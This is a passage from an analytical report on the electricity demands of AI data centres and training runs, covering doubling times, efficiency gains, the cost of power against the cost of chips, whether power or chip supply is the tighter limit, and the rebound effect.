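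Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Growth has slowed since March, and the doubling time is about 12 months if calculated from only the first and latest records. The planned sites imply about 17 months, which is probably too long because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction may not have started on the site that will hold the record in mid-2028.

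Some sites are also running late. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of a gigawatt or more would open during the year. By November, only New Carlisle had reached a gigawatt of IT power, though Colossus 2 and probably Abilene exceed a gigawatt with cooling included. In June, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's latest expansion that month, but its records date it to 19 October. The records do not include a cause, which could be power, chips or ordinary construction delays.

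The power needed for a single training run has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 45 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute when released, and found that power grew 2.1-fold a year. GPT-3 needed 4.8 MW in 2020, GPT-4 19 MW in 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 110 MW in 2025. The growth came mainly from using more GPUs, since the power per GPU rose only a few percent a year.

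Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full load together, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Actual consumption was lower because buyers had not yet installed some of the chips, and the installed ones did not all run at full power.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. These totals correspond to average loads of 47 GW and 108 GW. The projected growth is about 15% a year, far below the yearly doubling for the largest AI models, because ordinary data centres still used most of the electricity in 2024 and their use grows more slowly.

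### From growth in computing to growth in power

The energy for a training run is the number of operations divided by the operations per joule, and its average power is that energy divided by the length of the run. If utilisation and the site's overhead stay the same, the growth rates follow the same rule:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the middle of that range by the 40% yearly gain in efficiency gives

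4.5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.2

so power should have grown 3.2-fold a year, much more than the observed 2.1-fold or 2.2-fold. Longer training runs explain most of the difference. Run length has grown 26% to 50% a year, and including the middle of that range gives 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.38) = 2.3.

Epoch AI has published another breakdown, which covers ten years and counts shorter number formats separately. Hardware efficiency rose 12-fold in that time, shorter formats contributed a factor of 8, and longer runs a factor of 4. Converted to yearly rates, the two accounts compare as follows:

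| Yearly factor | Ten-year account | Recent account |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Shorter number formats | 1.23 | not counted |
| Longer training runs | 1.15 | 1.26–1.50 |
| All of these together | 1.81 | 1.76–2.10 |
| Growth in training compute | 4 | 4–5 |
| Implied growth in power | 2.2 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Observed growth in power | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Both accounts reproduce the observed growth, but they attribute different shares of it to each factor. In the ten-year account, chips became only 28% more efficient a year at a given number format. The choice of account matters for projections because number formats cannot keep getting shorter and training runs cannot keep getting longer. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer for a result.

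EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI, extends these trends to 2030. It projects that run length will grow only 10% to 20% a year, so more of the growth in computing would have to come from using more power. Power for the largest runs would rise 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The forecast does not model whether anyone can supply that much. Epoch AI notes that shorter runs might instead slow the growth in computing.

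Training Grok 3 took 110 MW. If the power used by the largest training runs grows 2.1-fold a year from there, it would reach about 1.2 GW in mid-2028 and 4.5 GW in early 2030. Sites now under construction could power the 2028 run, but none could power the 2030 run. Developers could split a run between sites, as Google DeepMind has done. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it thinks companies will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

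The records for single sites give a separate check on the 40% figure. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year, and its power has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing per watt therefore rose 43% a year. The agreement is partly luck, because different companies with different chips held the record at different times, and the capacity figures include gains from shorter number formats.

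The white paper gives more than 100 GW as a plausible capacity for AI as a whole by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States. That seems cautious, since growth of only 27% a year from the estimated 30 GW at the end of 2025 would reach 100 GW. It is also close to the International Energy Agency's projected average power draw for all data centres, so the two forecasts are consistent only if AI sites draw well below their capacity on average.

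### What electricity costs

Ho and colleagues estimate that in 2023, the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about a tenth as much as the chip. Chips have since become more expensive, and they draw more power.

NVIDIA's GB300 draws 1,400 W, twice as much as the H100. Its price follows from Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar. By that measure, which multiplies peak speed by the number of bits, the GB300 is 3.8 times as fast as the H100 and gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000. It therefore costs about

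26,000 × 3.8 ÷ 2.33 = $42,000

The five-year electricity bill for the chip alone, at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues used, is

1.4 kW × 43,800 hours × $0.10 = $6,100

or 15% of the price.

A fairer comparison includes the rest of the site on both sides. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the latest expansion of OpenAI's Abilene site added 100,800 B300 chips, 206 MW of IT power and $7.8 billion in capital cost. That is 2.04 kW and $77,000 per chip, including servers, networks and buildings. With 20% to 40% extra for cooling, each chip needs 2.45 to 2.86 kW.

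| | H100 alone, 2023 | GB300 alone | One B300's share of the Abilene site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $30,000 | $42,000 | $77,000 |
| Power | 0.7 kW | 1.4 kW | 2.45–2.86 kW |
| Five years of electricity | $3,100 | $6,100 | $10,700–12,500 |
| Electricity ÷ purchase cost | 10% | 15% | 14–16% |

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the last figure would be 7% to 8%, and at 20 cents it would be 28% to 32%. The table assumes that the chips run at full power for five years, which overstates the electricity bill. It also charges the whole cost of the buildings to one set of chips, which understates electricity's share because buildings last much longer than five years.

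The $77,000 figure is less reliable than it looks because Epoch AI evidently converts power to cost at a single rate. Dividing its cost figures by IT power gives about $38 million per megawatt at Abilene, at New Carlisle, at a site with Google's chips and at one with Huawei's. The figures therefore cannot be used to tell which company gets its computing more cheaply.

An operator that cannot get a grid connection can build a power plant. If a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt and the operator builds 50% more capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and maintenance, each megawatt of IT power would require $4.5 million to $5.3 million of plant. Fuel and upkeep at 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $2 million over five years.

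| Per megawatt of IT power, five years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, network and buildings | $38 million |
| Electricity from the grid at 10 cents | $5.3–6.1 million |
| Own gas plant, with fuel and upkeep | $6.3–7.4 million |

On these assumptions, the operator's own power supply costs about $1.1 million to $1.3 million more per megawatt, or 3% of the cost of the site. This holds even if the operator writes off the plant in five years, although it would last for decades.

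If a finished site loses its $38 million per megawatt of value evenly over five years, each month spent waiting for the grid costs about $630,000 per megawatt. A private plant recovers its extra cost if it lets the site open two months sooner. Power can therefore be the scarcest input at a site even though it is a small part of the total cost.

### Which limit comes first

Grid connections are slow because the utility must study whether its lines, transformers and power plants can carry the load, and then build whatever is missing. Applicants wait in a queue. A gigawatt site is also a very large load to add at one place. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of buildings with power, not chips, and could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. Epoch AI called power "a key constraint for AI data centers" when it launched its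 database of sites that year.

Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on more than 350 projects of over 100 MW announced since 2021. The largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers plan to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Others would combine grid power with some on-site generation. North America has 80% of the power capacity proposed in 2025.

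Plans for off-grid data centres suggest that the grid cannot deliver enough power in time, but also that developers believe they can manage without it. The proposed power plants may not be built, however, and developers who want gas turbines or transformers have to compete with other buyers.

Epoch AI argued in an essay that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and the cost figures support this. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the five-year cost of the Abilene site by only 12% to 14%, which a company that badly wants more computing would presumably pay. The 50 GW forecast for the United States in 2030 is also less than 5% of the country's generating capacity. Inference can run wherever power is available because it needs much less communication between sites than training does.

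The cost argument is strongest over several years. Spending more cannot get a transmission line finished within the next few months, so a company with chips in storage is short of power regardless of its long-run options.

Other evidence suggests that chips and their parts are scarcer than power. According to ITPro, a memory shortage has held back new supercomputers. The same shortage can limit AI computing, because a GPU can't work without its stacked memory.

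NVIDIA's prices are also consistent with a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e as a buyer gets from NVIDIA's GB300. Epoch AI warns that the comparison favours Google, which pays the manufacturing cost, while NVIDIA's customers also pay its profit margin. But NVIDIA can charge such a large margin more easily when customers cannot get enough chips elsewhere. The margin could also reflect the software that developers have written for NVIDIA's chips, which makes switching expensive.

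Chip makers are nevertheless increasing supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Together they had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s. If they provide as much computing per watt as Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses a recent TPU, they need about 1.4 GW of IT power, enough to fill a site larger than New Carlisle.

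Total computing capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive in quantity. A shortage of power could slow sales in the same way as a shortage of chips, so the trend alone is not enough to tell them apart.

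Buyers' behaviour is slightly better evidence. If much of the industry had been unable to power its chips, orders should have weakened. Instead, according to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion a year later, in constant dollars. This suggests that buyers as a group expected to find power for their chips, though many order far in advance and could have been wrong.

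Cooling and financing could also limit data-centre AI. In its profile of Colossus 2, Epoch AI (2026) predicts enough power equipment for 1.5 GW of IT hardware but enough fixed cooling for only about 1.39 GW, so SpaceXAI would need mobile coolers to use the rest. According to Epoch AI, the capital spending of the five largest American cloud companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, although its study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

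The limit probably varies by company and by period. Power is the binding constraint for an operator that has chips but no grid connection, and the time it takes to get power matters more than its price. For the industry as a whole over a few years, the output of chips and memory seems at least as restrictive, because it is easier to buy a power supply than memory that has not been made.

### What efficiency is worth when power is fixed

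At a site with a fixed power supply and enough chips to use it, output depends on computing per watt, which varies widely between sites. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene | NVIDIA B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
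| Lake Mariner (Anthropic) | Google TPU v7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

Abilene has 25% more computing capacity than New Carlisle on 21% less power. If New Carlisle matched Abilene's ratio, it would have 57% more computing capacity on the same power supply. Amazon would need another 590 MW to get the same increase with its present chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei needs about 2.6 times as much power at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as Abilene needs for the same peak capacity.

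At a site limited by power, a chip twice as efficient as the B300 could double output, but the operator would still have to buy twice as much computing hardware. If the number of chips were the limit instead, the operator would save only half the electricity bill, or 6% to 7% of the five-year cost.

Peak computing capacity is a rough measure of output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On these estimates, agentic inference capacity per unit of peak computing rose about 1.8-fold. If FLOP per joule also rose 40% that year, agentic output per watt rose about 2.5-fold. An operator with a fixed power supply can therefore increase its output much faster than the FLOP-per-joule trend suggests.

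### Why better chips have not reduced electricity use

If chips become 40% more efficient each year, electricity use falls only if computing grows by less than 40%. Quarterly sales of computing capacity have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so the power needed for each year's new chips still grows by a factor of

2.5 ÷ 1.4 = 1.8

A common explanation is the rebound effect, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. He argued that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so people used engines more and burned more coal in total. The same could happen with computing, but lower electricity costs alone can't explain much of the growth in AI. Electricity makes up only 12% to 14% of Abilene's five-year cost, so a 40% gain in efficiency lowers the cost of computing by about 4%. A saving that small would hardly cause a 2.5-fold increase in purchases.

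Most of the growth comes from other sources. Performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7 a year. Buyers spent $15.5 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2023 and about four times as much two years later. They spent more mainly because they expected AI to become more valuable, and lower electricity bills were a minor consideration.

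Software has made AI much cheaper to use, which is closer to what Jevons described. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Users have responded by giving models longer and harder tasks. Coding agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

Chip makers increase the speed of their chips by more than the efficiency, so each new chip draws more power, as happened between NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin. A site with a fixed power supply can run fewer of the new chips, but the operator still uses all the power, so the whole efficiency gain becomes additional computing. The site's electricity use could fall only if the operator ran out of chips or of work for them.

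Efficiency gains sometimes keep pace with growth in computing. Koomey and other researchers estimated in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only about 6%. Operators achieved this partly by moving work from small, poorly used server rooms to large sites with efficient cooling and busy machines. AI companies have less to gain from that change, because they already run large sites and keep expensive accelerators busy. Computing also grew by only about 26% a year in that period, slowly enough for efficiency to keep up.
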